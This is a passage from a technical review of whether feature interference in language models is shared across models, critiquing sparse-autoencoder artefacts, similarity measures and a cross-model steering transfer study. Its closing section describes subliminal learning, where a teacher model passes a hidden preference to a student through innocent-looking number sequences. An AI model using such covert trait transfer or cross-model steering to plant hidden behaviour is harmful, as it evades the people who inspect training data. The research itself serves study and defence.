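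### How SAEs create overlaps

Even when a model has perfect features, an SAE can lower its loss by learning directions for them that overlap more than the model's own directions do. Researchers have described three ways this happens.

*Feature splitting* occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens beginning with a capital "L" and another for tokens beginning with a small "l". If each direction is the sum of a shared "L" part and an equally long part of its own, their cosine is 0.5. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that such shared parts are common. They trained a second SAE on the dictionary of an existing one, and many of the directions in that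 dictionary were combinations of a few more general ones.

Absorption is harder to spot. It can only occur when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". A dictionary with a separate entry for each feature would activate two entries for "short". The SAE activates only one by adding the "starts with S" direction to its direction for "short" and switching the general feature off for that word. In a toy model with perpendicular features, Chanin and colleagues found that the specific direction became the sum of both, which makes its cosine with the general direction 0.71 instead of 0.

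If "snake" absorbed the same letter feature, the directions for "short" and "snake" would have a cosine of 0.5, and someone comparing their descriptions would see two unrelated concepts that interfere. The same would happen in every model, since English spelling doesn't depend on the random seed. In practice the effect may be much weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, the direction for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with a "starts with S" direction that the researchers had found without an SAE. If the directions for two words each contained that much of it, the shared part would add about 0.014 to their cosine.

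The mixing of correlated features, the last of the three, is probably the most serious here. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few directions adds a bit of each missing feature to the directions of features correlated with it. The amount added is negative when the features are negatively correlated. Wider dictionaries did this less, but all those they trained on language models, with up to 65,536 features, still did it to some extent.

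A dictionary of the right size can have the same problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used five perpendicular features, four of which were correlated with the fifth but not with one another. Inputs had two active features on average. An SAE with L0 set to 2 found all five directions. With L0 set to 1.8, it mixed some of the fifth feature into each of the other four, even though it started from the correct directions. In a larger example, the mixed dictionary had a lower squared error than the true one (2.73 versus 4.88), so training moves the SAE away from the true features.

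If each of the four directions includes a quarter as much of the fifth feature as of its own, each overlaps with the fifth by about 0.24 and any two of the four overlap by about 0.06, even though the model keeps all five features perpendicular. The 0.06 stays the same if all four include the fifth feature with a negative sign, so two topics that merely tend not to appear with the same third topic would also end up with a small positive overlap.

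In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average size of the cosines rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that public SAEs often have an L0 under 100. Interference measured with such an SAE may actually be correlations in the text. Because models from different families are trained on similar text, these false overlaps could recur across families, just as real ones would. This could affect Gong and colleagues' transfer study, which took its interfering pairs from ready-made SAEs.

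SAE researchers treat high cosines as a warning sign. *Tree SAE* (2026) takes them to mean that several SAE features represent the same information, and *C²R* (2026) uses them to find redundant features during training. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) added a penalty on overlaps to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and then fine-tuned the model around it. This shrank the overlaps without lowering accuracy on school mathematics problems. Since the model changed too, the result doesn't show that the original overlaps were artefacts. But an SAE trained to avoid overlap can't be used to measure how much overlap a model has.

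### Controls for a claim of shared interference

A convincing comparison between two models would begin with several SAEs per model, each trained from a different random start. Features that reappear across a model's SAEs are better candidates for its true features. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the directions on which two SAEs agreed also tended to be closer to the true ones, with a correlation of 0.625. Repeated SAEs also provide a baseline for comparing models. A correlation of 0.5 between the overlap tables of two different models is close to the best possible result if tables from two SAEs on the same model correlate at only 0.6, but it is a poor result if they correlate at 0.95.

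Training SAEs with more seeds won't reveal absorption or mixing, because both lower the loss, so every seed will probably make the same mistake. Changing L0 and the dictionary size is a better test, since overlap that comes from the model should remain. A stricter test would keep the recorded feature activations, assign each feature a new random direction, and train new SAEs on artificial activations built from the two. Any agreement between two such dictionaries would have to come from the text and the SAE method.

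A simpler control is to run the whole procedure, from SAE training to the final comparison of overlaps, on randomly initialised copies of both models. A result that also appears between these untrained networks can't be due to what the models learned in training. This control does not catch every error caused by the SAEs, because a random network lacks the more abstract features that an SAE might mix up in a trained one.

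Shuffling the matches between two models' features tests whether the models share an interference pattern. The shuffle leaves both overlap distributions unchanged and destroys only the correspondence between pairs, so real agreement must be higher than agreement under shuffled matches. A fully random shuffle is too easy a test, because names of cities will overlap with names of countries in almost any model. The shuffle should exchange features only with others of similar topic and frequency. The original matches should also come from activations on the same text rather than from directions, because if two features each point the same way in both dictionaries, their overlap agrees automatically.

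The last control avoids SAEs by reading directions from the weights, as the studies of image classifiers did. A language model's final weight matrix has a direction for every token, so researchers can compare two models with the same vocabulary without learning a dictionary, matching features or describing them in words. But this works only for features that correspond to a single token, such as "Paris", and not for categories such as "place name".

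## Comparing feature geometry across model sizes and families

A language model's final weight matrix has a direction for every token, so researchers can measure the overlaps between tokens without a sparse autoencoder. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured these overlaps in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. In all four families, the mean squared cosine between token directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* as the width *m* grew. The measurements were noisy, and Liu, Liu and Gore did not fit a curve to them.

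### Why overlaps shrink as 1/m

They had expected this because of results from a toy model. They used the network of Elhage and colleagues, with 1,000 features and *m* dimensions, where *m* ranged from 10 to 100. The *i*-th most common feature appeared with frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. A modified form of weight decay pushed every feature direction towards length 1, which made the network represent all the features. The loss was then roughly proportional to 1/*m* for a wide range of α.

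The explanation is geometric. An active feature *j* causes a squared error of roughly $(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$ in the readout of feature *i*, and the mean of these squares cannot fall much below 1/*m* when there are many more features than the *m* dimensions. In the real models, the part of the loss that depends on width fell similarly, as $m^{-0.91}$.

The same law holds across developers and a thousandfold range of model sizes, but this is hardly evidence of shared interference, because random directions follow it too. In the smaller models, even the best possible arrangement of directions would have almost the same average.

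Training affects how the overlaps are distributed in the toy networks, even where their average looks random. In most of these networks, the overlaps among the well-represented features, usually the frequent ones, were more even than those of random directions, while the remaining features had larger overlaps. When feature frequencies were very unequal, the spread among the well-represented features could exceed the random level.

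Later work found a limit to the law. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained toy networks on 10,000 features with identical statistics, about 50 of them active in each input. Narrow networks gave some features almost no direction at all, and their loss fell only slowly with width. The 1/*m* law appeared above a critical width, which grows roughly as

$$E\log\frac{n}{E}$$

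for *n* features of which *E* are active on average. Here that is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Since the features were identical, only chance could decide which ones a narrow network left out.

Their theory replaces the interference on each readout with random noise of the right size, and it predicts the trained networks' losses well. So for independent features, the loss from interference again does not depend on which features overlap.

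### Representational similarity analysis

To find out whether the same pairs overlap in two models, researchers need a measure that works for models of different widths. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, correlates the distances between every pair of items in one model with the distances between the same pairs in the other, so the models' axes don't have to correspond.

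The items compared in representational similarity analysis (RSA) are often inputs, but they can also be feature directions. For directions of length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine, so ranking pairs from closest to farthest is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest cosine. Using RSA on feature directions therefore compares their interference patterns.

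Suppose two models have these cosines between four concepts:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| cat–invoice | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| cat–violin | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| dog–invoice | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| dog–violin | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| invoice–violin | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the columns is 0.95. The rank (Spearman) correlation, which is common in RSA, is only 0.43, because it counts the cat–dog overlap only as the largest of six, regardless of how much larger it is. Without the cat–dog pair, both correlations are exactly zero, so the 0.95 comes almost entirely from cats resembling dogs in both models. A fully random shuffle of model B's labels doesn't reveal this, because the Pearson correlation then averages zero.

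### SAE features in related models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied RSA to SAE dictionaries. They ran the same text through two models and matched each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. They discarded features that responded mainly to tokens such as punctuation and spaces, required matched features to share at least one of their five top tokens, and kept only one-to-one matches. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The matching requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so they compared only models from the same developer, such as two sizes of Pythia or two generations of Gemma.

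For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings of the same features. The SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. SVCCA drops the coordinates that vary least in each model, then finds weighted sums of the remaining coordinates that correlate between the two models.

The SVCCA figure is more impressive but is weaker evidence about interference, because weighted sums can stretch a space as well as rotate it. Stretching a plane threefold along its first axis turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1) into (3, 1) and (−3, 1), which have a cosine of −0.8. SVCCA can largely undo such a stretch, so two models can score high on it even if their features overlap quite differently.

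The low RSA score of 0.195 may not be far below the best achievable score. Lan and colleagues also compared Gemma-1-2B with its own instruction-tuned version, and RSA reached only 0.25. Instruction tuning usually changes a model's internal directions only a little, so much of the shortfall from 1 probably comes from the SAEs. This comparison is rough because the models and layers differ. SAE errors can also raise a score if both dictionaries mix the same correlated features.

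One of their tests shuffled the feature matches only within a single topic, such as emotions. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 emotion features had an SVCCA score of 0.83 with the correct matches and 0.15 with shuffled ones. For countries, the scores were 0.72 and 0.14. The two models therefore also arrange features similarly within these topics. Between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the difference for countries was not statistically significant (0.39 against 0.17, *p* = 0.07). This shuffle compares only related concepts, so it doesn't test for overlap between an emotion and a country.

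They also found very little similarity between SAEs for a trained Pythia-70M and SAEs for a copy with random weights. This rules out the idea that any two SAE dictionaries would match. To rule out that the text alone contributes to similarity, they would have had to randomise both models.

### Token directions within a family

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared the directions of the same tokens in different models, without using SAEs or matching. They sampled 20,000 tokens, calculated the cosine between every pair in each model, and took the Pearson correlation between the models' tables of cosines, which would be about zero if the tables were unrelated. They compared models only with others in the same family (GPT-2, Llama 3 or Gemma 2).

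Most correlations in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families were high despite the models' different widths, and those between Llama 3 models and their instruction-tuned versions were close to 1. However, correlations among the Gemma 2 models were low. For the larger Llama 3 models, which use one matrix to read tokens in and another to score the next token, correlations were high only for the scoring matrix. A shared developer and vocabulary are therefore not enough to produce a shared interference pattern, and a pattern can recur in one part of a model but not in another.

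For the same reason as in the four-concept example, a high correlation between these tables doesn't settle the question, even though most of their roughly 200 million token pairs are presumably unrelated. Suppose 1% of the pairs are related and have a cosine of 0.5 in both models, while all other pairs overlap at random and independently. The correlation between the tables would be about 0.72 for two models with 1,024 dimensions and about 0.91 for two with 4,096. It rises with width because random overlaps shrink, so the related pairs account for more of the variation.

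This may also explain an apparent conflict with Anthropic's two one-layer models, whose useful weights agreed but whose interference weights mostly did not. Lee's high correlations are compatible with the same pattern between tokens. One could test this by removing the related pairs from the tables and correlating the rest.

### Neighbouring texts in different families

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 open models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They could compare models from different developers because they matched whole texts. They gave each model the same 2,048 web texts and, for each text and layer, found the ten other texts with the most similar activations at the last token. Their score for two layers is the average share of these neighbours that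 the layers have in common, which would be 10/2047, or about 0.005, by chance.

The real scores were far higher. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths agreed more than other layers did (largest *p*-value 0.005). This match between similar depths disappeared when the inputs were random strings of characters. Early and late layers still agreed on those inputs, apparently because both grouped strings by their last few characters.

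The neighbours of the ice-climbing text included a report on a Swedish prosecutor and a quiz about a baking programme. Interference between unrelated concepts could explain these matches, because the dot product of two activation vectors includes the overlap between every feature of one text and every feature of the other. Two texts with no feature in common can therefore be neighbours if those overlaps are large enough.

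A shared feature is more likely in this case because many of the neighbouring texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. At later layers, the two models agreed on six of ten neighbours for the same text. None of the six were among Llama's neighbours at earlier layers, and Wolfram and Schein found no property common to them. They may have missed one, or the models may share some interference. Neighbour scores cannot distinguish these explanations.

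### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest claim about agreement between models. It proposes that as neural networks improve, their representations of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. If this were literally true, it would nearly settle whether features interfere in the same way across models. If two models agreed on the distance between every pair of inputs, one model's representations would be a rotated copy of the other's, and the features they share would overlap by the same amounts.

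Their evidence included neighbour scores, with ten neighbours per item, for 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. They also found that the trend towards more agreement in better language models levelled off for recent ones.

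*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that adding items while keeping ten neighbours makes the test stricter, which explains at least part of that drop. Koepke and colleagues likewise found that agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood always contained 1% of the collection. They conclude that images and text share broad categories but not fine detail. Two models of the same kind of data kept agreeing as the collection grew, so this criticism applies less to comparisons between language models.

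Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with model width even when the representations are unrelated, a problem that affects language models. For two unrelated sets of random activations, each with *d* equally variable dimensions and measured on *n* inputs, centred kernel alignment, one such score, is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. Scores can also rise with depth, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and the maximum tends to be higher by chance when there are more pairs.

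They corrected for both effects by shuffling one model's inputs many times and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores. The convergence found with global measures then largely disappeared. Image and text models still had the same items as neighbours, but the distances between items did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that only local relations converge and reports shared relations across the whole space, but it also found that the trend with model capacity weakened as the test required closer numerical agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar philosophical worry, that some of the measured alignment may reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality.

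The remaining evidence covers the wrong pairs for studying interference, because neighbour scores consider only the most similar items. An overlap of 0.1 between "invoice" and "violin", for example, would normally be far too small to make them neighbours. Two models could therefore agree on every neighbour and still have unrelated overlaps between everything else. Neighbour scores also ignore the numerical values of the overlaps, which determine how much one feature disturbs another.

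### Shared training text

The obvious explanation for agreement between models is that they learned from similar text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail how text can determine geometry. How often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, so January and March are related in the same way as June and August. A table of frequencies with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its principal components. The slowest pair of waves places the months evenly around a circle, much as in the toy network of Prieto and colleagues, so in this plane two months *k* steps apart have a cosine similarity of cos(30° × *k*). Karkada and colleagues proved such results, which don't depend on the random seed or the developer, for word-embedding models and found that the predictions also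 matched large language models.

They then removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, but the circle persisted at moderate widths. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects which other words each month occurs with. January and February can both become associated with snow without appearing in the same sentence. Training text can therefore produce the same overlap in two models, even between words that never appear together. The same could happen with concepts that look unrelated but occur in the same kinds of documents.

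Still, shared training text doesn't fully determine the geometry, as Anthropic's one-layer models showed. Lee and colleagues assumed, without having details of the training data, that it was largely the same within each model family, yet the Gemma 2 models matched each other poorly. The names of months have unusually strong and regular statistics in text. For most pairs of unrelated words, the geometry probably depends more on the model's seed and design than it does for months.

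Comparisons between families can't separate the effects of training text, architecture and random seed, because the models differ in all three. A controlled experiment would train two architectures on the same text, and one architecture on two collections with no documents in common, using several seeds for each. If training text is the main cause of similar geometry, the geometry should be more similar between the two architectures than between the models trained on different collections. The comparison would have to exclude pairs of features with related meanings, such as cats and dogs, because models in both groups will represent those pairs similarly.

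## Testing whether interference found in small models predicts larger ones

If two models shared an interference pattern, researchers could study one and predict how the other would behave. To try this, Gong and colleagues looked for overlapping but apparently unrelated features in two small language models and checked whether activating one feature moved the model's predictions towards the other. They then used their findings to choose text for larger Llama and Gemma models.

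### Measuring overlap, meaning and effect

The small models were Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, for which Neuronpedia has SAEs for every major part of every layer. Gong and colleagues measured interference as the cosine similarity between SAE directions, and relatedness as the cosine similarity between gloss embeddings.

In Pythia-70M, 14.5% of feature pairs had an interference above 0.1, roughly twelve times the 1.2% or so expected for random directions in 512 dimensions. The dictionary's directions are therefore not scattered evenly over the whole space, but this is weak evidence of more specific structure, because random directions confined to about 110 of the 512 dimensions would also exceed 0.1 in 14.5% of pairs. The excess also includes pairs with related meanings and any overlaps that the SAE itself created, and we can't tell from it whether the same pairs overlap in another model.

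To find pairs of unrelated features, Gong and colleagues clustered each layer's features by the similarity of their descriptions. They then picked target features at random, 180 in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2-Small, and paired each with features from other clusters. They repeated this with four similarity cutoffs, from 0.40 down to 0.15, to check that the results did not depend on one definition of "unrelated". They sorted the pairs into five bands of interference, the highest starting at 0.4. Few features had a partner in that band, and most of those partners had similar meanings, so the most interesting pairs, those with high interference but unrelated meanings, are rare.

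The effect of an intervention is the change in the model's next-word prediction. A language model wrote unfinished sentences that should end in one of the target feature's tokens, such as "After a long flight, we finally arrived in" for "London". Let *O*(*t*) be the probability that the model gives to token *t*, $E_t$ the token's embedding, and *T* the set of tokens that activate the target feature most strongly. The main measure is

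$$c = \sum_t O(t)\,\max_{s\in T}\cos(E_t, E_s),$$

and the result is the relative change in *c*. Each possible next token counts according to how similar it is to the closest target token.

Suppose the only target token is "London", whose embedding has a cosine of 0.5 with "Paris" and 0.1 with "the". If the model gives "London" 10%, "Paris" 10% and "the" 80%, *c* is 0.23. Moving 20 percentage points from "the" to "Paris" raises *c* to 0.31, an increase of 35%, although "London" is no more likely than before. A second measure, weighted overlap, would not change, because it counts only the probability of the target tokens.

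The main measure can overestimate interference. In one published example, the target feature was expressions of sadness, and the sentence was about a woman who had just heard bad news. Steering GPT-2-Small along a feature for good or bad outcomes made "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" more likely, and "bad" and "guilty" less likely. Words for opposite emotions appear in similar sentences and often have similar embeddings, so a shift towards gratitude can count as a shift towards sadness.

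### Results within the small models

Steering along an interfering feature moved the predictions towards the target feature, and the effect grew with the interference between the two features. In one example, steering Pythia-70M along a feature for certain surnames made "Berlin" and "London" more likely as destinations for a trip. The trend held at all four cutoffs and in regressions that controlled for the similarity of the glosses and the type of layer. It also held in a check on a single layer of Pythia-70M with glosses from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.

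The readout formula predicts this. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.4, steering along the interfering one shifts the target's readout 40% as much as steering along the target's own direction. But the same would happen if the overlap were an SAE artefact. An SAE that has mixed part of the "place name" direction into its "surname" direction will produce a steering vector that promotes place names, even if the two features are perpendicular in the model. So the results within each model confirm that overlaps between dictionary directions predict the effects of steering with those directions, but they don't show that the model's own features interfere.

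The absolute size of the effects may also be misleading, because Gong and colleagues tried several steering strengths for each sentence and recorded the best result. The best of several attempts tends to be positive even for a useless vector, so comparing the effects with those of randomly chosen features is more informative than comparing them with zero.

The effects were about a hundred times smaller in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M, partly because steering with the target's own direction barely changed the output for many targets. When Gong and colleagues removed these targets, the average effect became about 100 times larger in GPT-2-Small and 5 times larger in Pythia-70M, which narrowed the gap to roughly tenfold. They suspected that effects fade in deeper models, but Gemma-2-2B, which is deeper than GPT-2-Small, showed a larger effect. With weighted overlap, all three models had effects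 of similar size, so the gap seems to depend partly on the choice of measure.

The results were more puzzling when Gong and colleagues steered with gradients instead of SAE directions. For each interfering feature, they took the text that activated it most strongly and calculated how the layer's activations responded to small changes in the most important token. These gradients had about ten times the effect of SAE directions, but the effect hardly depended on interference. Gradients from the target feature's own text were actually less effective than gradients from the interfering features' text.

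If overlap with the target caused the effect, the target's own text should have worked best. Gong and colleagues suggest that token gradients are not tied to the interference levels that the SAE defines. That is plausible, but then successful gradient steering is not evidence of interference as they measured it.

### From small models to larger ones

For the text-based transfer test, Gong and colleagues chose eight types of target word: places, people, emotions, colours, animals, science, numbers and times. For each type, they used the small models' SAEs to find features that overlapped with the target features but had dissimilar glosses, and collected the tokens that activated those features most strongly. Tokens from features with interference above 0.5 formed the high-interference set, and tokens from features with interference between 0.2 and 0.5 formed the low-interference set. The remaining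 tokens formed the random set.

They then placed text from one of these sets before an unfinished sentence and counted how often words of the target type rose into the model's top predictions. The larger models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-9B. The test did not use these models' internal directions, so no SAE for a larger model could distort it.

For places, numbers and science, high-interference text succeeded more often than random text in all three larger models. The gains ranged from 0.25 to about 6 percentage points, and eight of the nine were statistically significant. Results were mixed for the other five types, which Gong and colleagues list in an appendix as lacking strong generalisability. The table shows the success rate with high-interference text minus the rate with random text, in percentage points. An "s" marks the gains they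 report as significant.

| Target words | Pythia-70M | GPT-2-Small | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −3.29 | +2.31 s | +2.34 s | +2.29 s | +0.32 |
| Animals | −1.34 | −3.39 | +1.87 s | +1.37 s | +2.55 s |
| Emotions | +5.45 s | +3.06 s | −1.43 | +4.50 s | +0.35 |
| Colours | −3.91 | −1.36 | +1.04 | +0.64 | −2.09 |
| Times | +4.00 s | +10.13 s | −0.37 | −0.84 | +1.48 s |

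Across all eight types, 15 of the 24 gains in the larger models were significant at the 5% level. We would expect only one or two if the choice of text made no difference, so the larger models evidently responded differently to the two kinds of text. But their responses often did not follow the pattern expected from shared interference.

The small and larger models differed most clearly on animals. All three larger models showed a significant gain, while both small models, which had supplied the tokens, did worse than with random text. The effect that made animal words more likely in Llama and Gemma can't have carried over from the small models, because they didn't have it. For times, both small models showed clear gains, but Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B showed none.

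The effect should also grow with interference. Among the five types in the table, high-interference text had a larger effect than low-interference text in 11 of the 15 tests on larger models, which is only weak support. In Gemma-2-9B, low-interference text had the larger effect for people, colours and times.

One result suggests that the success rate measures something besides a shift towards the target. Gemma-2-9B had a success rate of 26% when given text from the animal features themselves, compared with 38% when given random text. If the rate measured only a shift towards animal words, we would expect it to be at least as high for text about animals as for random text.

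### What else differs between the texts

The random set was not a random sample of the vocabulary. For places in Pythia-70M, it excluded the roughly 35,600 tokens that strongly activated at least one feature overlapping with a place feature, which left only 13,323. The remaining tokens could be rarer than the excluded ones or come from different kinds of text, and either difference could change how much they disturb a prediction.

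The high-interference set was even more unusual. It initially contained 10,185 tokens, but Gong and colleagues removed 9,535 that also belonged to the low-interference set, leaving 650. These remaining tokens strongly activate a feature with high interference but none with moderate interference, so they probably activate few features overall. An earlier version of the paper describes many high-interference tokens as punctuation-like, such as line breaks. Formatting before a sentence might shift a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to places.

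Ambiguous words are another possible cause. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) found in nine models that neuron activations were more similar for one word used in two different senses than for two different words with the same meaning. All language models trained on English encounter the same ambiguous words, so such effects could recur across models without any shared compression of unrelated concepts.

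A simple control would be to test each of the eight existing token sets on all eight types of target word. If the tokens carry specific interference, those chosen for places should raise place words more than animal or number words. If they raise all types about equally, they are just more disruptive than the random set.

The test also requires less agreement between the small models than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract describes interference patterns "shared by two small models", but when testing the larger models, Gong and colleagues included tokens that interfered in either small model.

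The earlier version reports a more direct comparison. For places, 1,309 tokens in Pythia-70M and 932 in GPT-2-Small had interference above 0.5, and 193 were in both groups. If each group were a random sample from a shared vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, only about 24 would be expected in both. The actual overlap was about eight times larger. Some of it could come from tokens, such as line breaks, that activate many features in any model, but the result suggests that the overlap is more than coincidence.

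Gong and colleagues also traced the most effective texts back to pairs of features that appeared in several models. One pair joined medical and cell biology with punctuation patterns. It appeared in the first layer of Pythia-70M, about a quarter of the way through Gemma-2-9B, and close to the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. That is odd for a shared structure, since Wolfram and Schein found that models agree best at similar relative depths. But the positions in the larger models are only estimates from activation patterns. The pairs also come from the cases that worked best, so they illustrate what shared interference might look like but don't show how common it is.

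### The success rate above 95%

Gong and colleagues report that gradient steering brought target words into the ten most likely next words of Llama-3.1-8B in over 95% of cases. Compared with gains of a few percentage points from text, this looks like very strong evidence of transfer.

However, Gong and colleagues used the small models only to choose the text. They then ran that text through Llama, calculated the gradients from Llama's own activations, and tuned the steering strength on Llama. The success rate therefore mainly shows how easily one can steer Llama with a vector made for it. Even in the small models, the effect of such vectors hardly depended on interference.

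The appendix illustrates the method with examples but gives no success rate for vectors made from random text. Without that rate, 95% is hard to interpret, especially if the researchers searched for a vector that worked. If an arbitrary vector succeeded on a given sentence 10% of the time, trying 30 of them would produce at least one success in 96% of cases (1 − 0.9³⁰).

The test sentences also make success easier. In each one, a word of the target type is already a plausible next word, so a vector that only makes "the" and "a" less likely will tend to raise the probability of place names after "arrived in" and personal names after "a package from". The published examples fit this. Text with the gloss "quantitative data points related to statistics and performance metrics" raised the probability of "Afghanistan" in one sentence and "Paul" in another, where "Paul" gained 26 percentage points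 while "the" lost 10 and "a" lost 8. An overlap between statistics and places would not explain why the same kind of text also makes personal names more likely.

Strong steering can also damage the model's general performance. Gong and colleagues tested 174 of the vectors for places on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. They first reduced the vectors to a quarter of their strength, because the full strength had probably impaired the model substantially. Even then, 149 of the vectors lowered accuracy and 25 raised it. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.77%, from a starting level of 77.2%.

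### Neurons connected to hundreds of features

Gong and colleagues also looked at individual neurons in the two small models. After merging features with similar meanings, they counted a neuron as connected to a feature if the connection weight was above 0.2. More than a third of the connected neurons had only one or two connections. A few, which they call "super-neurons", had more than 500.

Random directions could not produce such neurons. In a layer with 512 neurons, a random direction of length 1 has a weight of more than 0.2 on a given neuron about 5 times in a million. With 32,768 random directions, most neurons would get no weight that large. Something in the model or the SAE concentrates hundreds of features on the same few neurons. These neurons may be unusually active on almost all text, so that many SAE directions include them.

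When Gong and colleagues changed the activations of single neurons, those with more connections generally affected the output more. Amplifying super-neurons had a very large effect, but switching them off had less effect than switching off neurons with fewer connections.

This asymmetry arises partly because the interventions differ in size. Switching off a neuron with activation *a* changes its activation by *a*, whereas multiplying the activation by 20, the largest factor they used, changes it by 19*a*. This applies to every neuron, so it can't explain why switching off super-neurons had so little effect. Their activations may be nearly constant and carry little information about the input, or other neurons may be able to compensate for their loss.

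The experiment examines the neuron assignment in only the two small models. It doesn't test whether the larger models have super-neurons, or whether a retrained Pythia-70M would attach the same features to its super-neurons.

### Whether transfer refutes accidental polysemanticity

Gong and colleagues argue that theories of accidental polysemanticity can't explain the transfer between models. Neither of the two papers they cite for such theories fits that description well.

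Marshall and Kirchner's theory of efficient codes doesn't specify which features share neurons, so regular overlaps don't contradict it. Lecomte and colleagues present chance collisions as a second cause of polysemanticity, which can operate alongside the usual one, a shortage of neurons. Finding regular overlaps in a language model that is short of neurons would therefore not rule out chance collisions in other networks. Testing for them would require retraining a network that has neurons to spare and checking whether the same unrelated features collide each time.

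The gains from text, if better controls confirm them, would support a weaker claim, that chance alone doesn't decide every overlap in every model. If it did, interference measured in Pythia-70M would contain no information about Llama. But the gains are small enough that most interference could still be specific to each model. An average gain of 4 percentage points could arise if the text changed the result in one prompt out of 25 and had no effect in the other 24.

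### Independent tests

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the transfer experiments. Gong and colleagues have released their code, evaluation scripts and synthetic data, but withhold the lists of shared interfering directions because of the risk of misuse. Other researchers can therefore repeat the procedure, but they can't check the original pairs directly.

The closest independent support comes from Stevinson and colleagues, who measured the feature overlaps in both networks of each pair, a step missing from the language-model experiments. Their perturbations transferred far more often when the overlaps agreed. This suggests that shared interference can cause behaviour to carry over between networks, at least in small ones with known features. An equivalent test for the language models would measure the relevant overlaps in Gemma-2-9B, for example with Google DeepMind's public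 SAEs, and check whether the texts with the largest effects are those whose features also overlap in that model.

Even features that two models share may work differently in each. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary for four language models, in which each feature has a counterpart in every model. Steering with a shared feature often produced related changes in behaviour, but the measured causal effects were far from identical. Features that only detect particular tokens never steered the output. This is a potential problem for the transfer test, which selects tokens by how strongly they activate a feature and assumes that the feature then influences the prediction.

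### Hidden traits that pass between models

Subliminal learning at first seemed to be evidence against structure shared across models. Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model with a preference for a certain animal generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, although the numbers never mentioned the animal. According to *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this worked only if the teacher and student were the same model. Numbers from a GPT model, for instance, had no such effect on a Qwen model.

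Interference could explain this. If the feature for "owl" overlaps with the features for certain numbers, a preference for owls would make those numbers slightly more likely, and training on them would strengthen the preference. If every model had the same overlaps, the trait should pass between any two models, so its failure to do so would suggest that the overlaps are specific to each model. Cloud and colleagues instead explained the transfer by the teacher and student starting from the same weights. They showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, learning from the teacher's outputs moves such a student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

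This limit has exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the number experiment on many pairs of small models, varying the initial weights, the order of the training data, the training text, the size and the architecture. They found statistically significant transfer in every condition. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the animal more than every control student did. The table gives the share of successful runs, followed by the median increase in the animal's probability among those runs.

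| Teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Same initial weights, different data | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Different initial weights, same data | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
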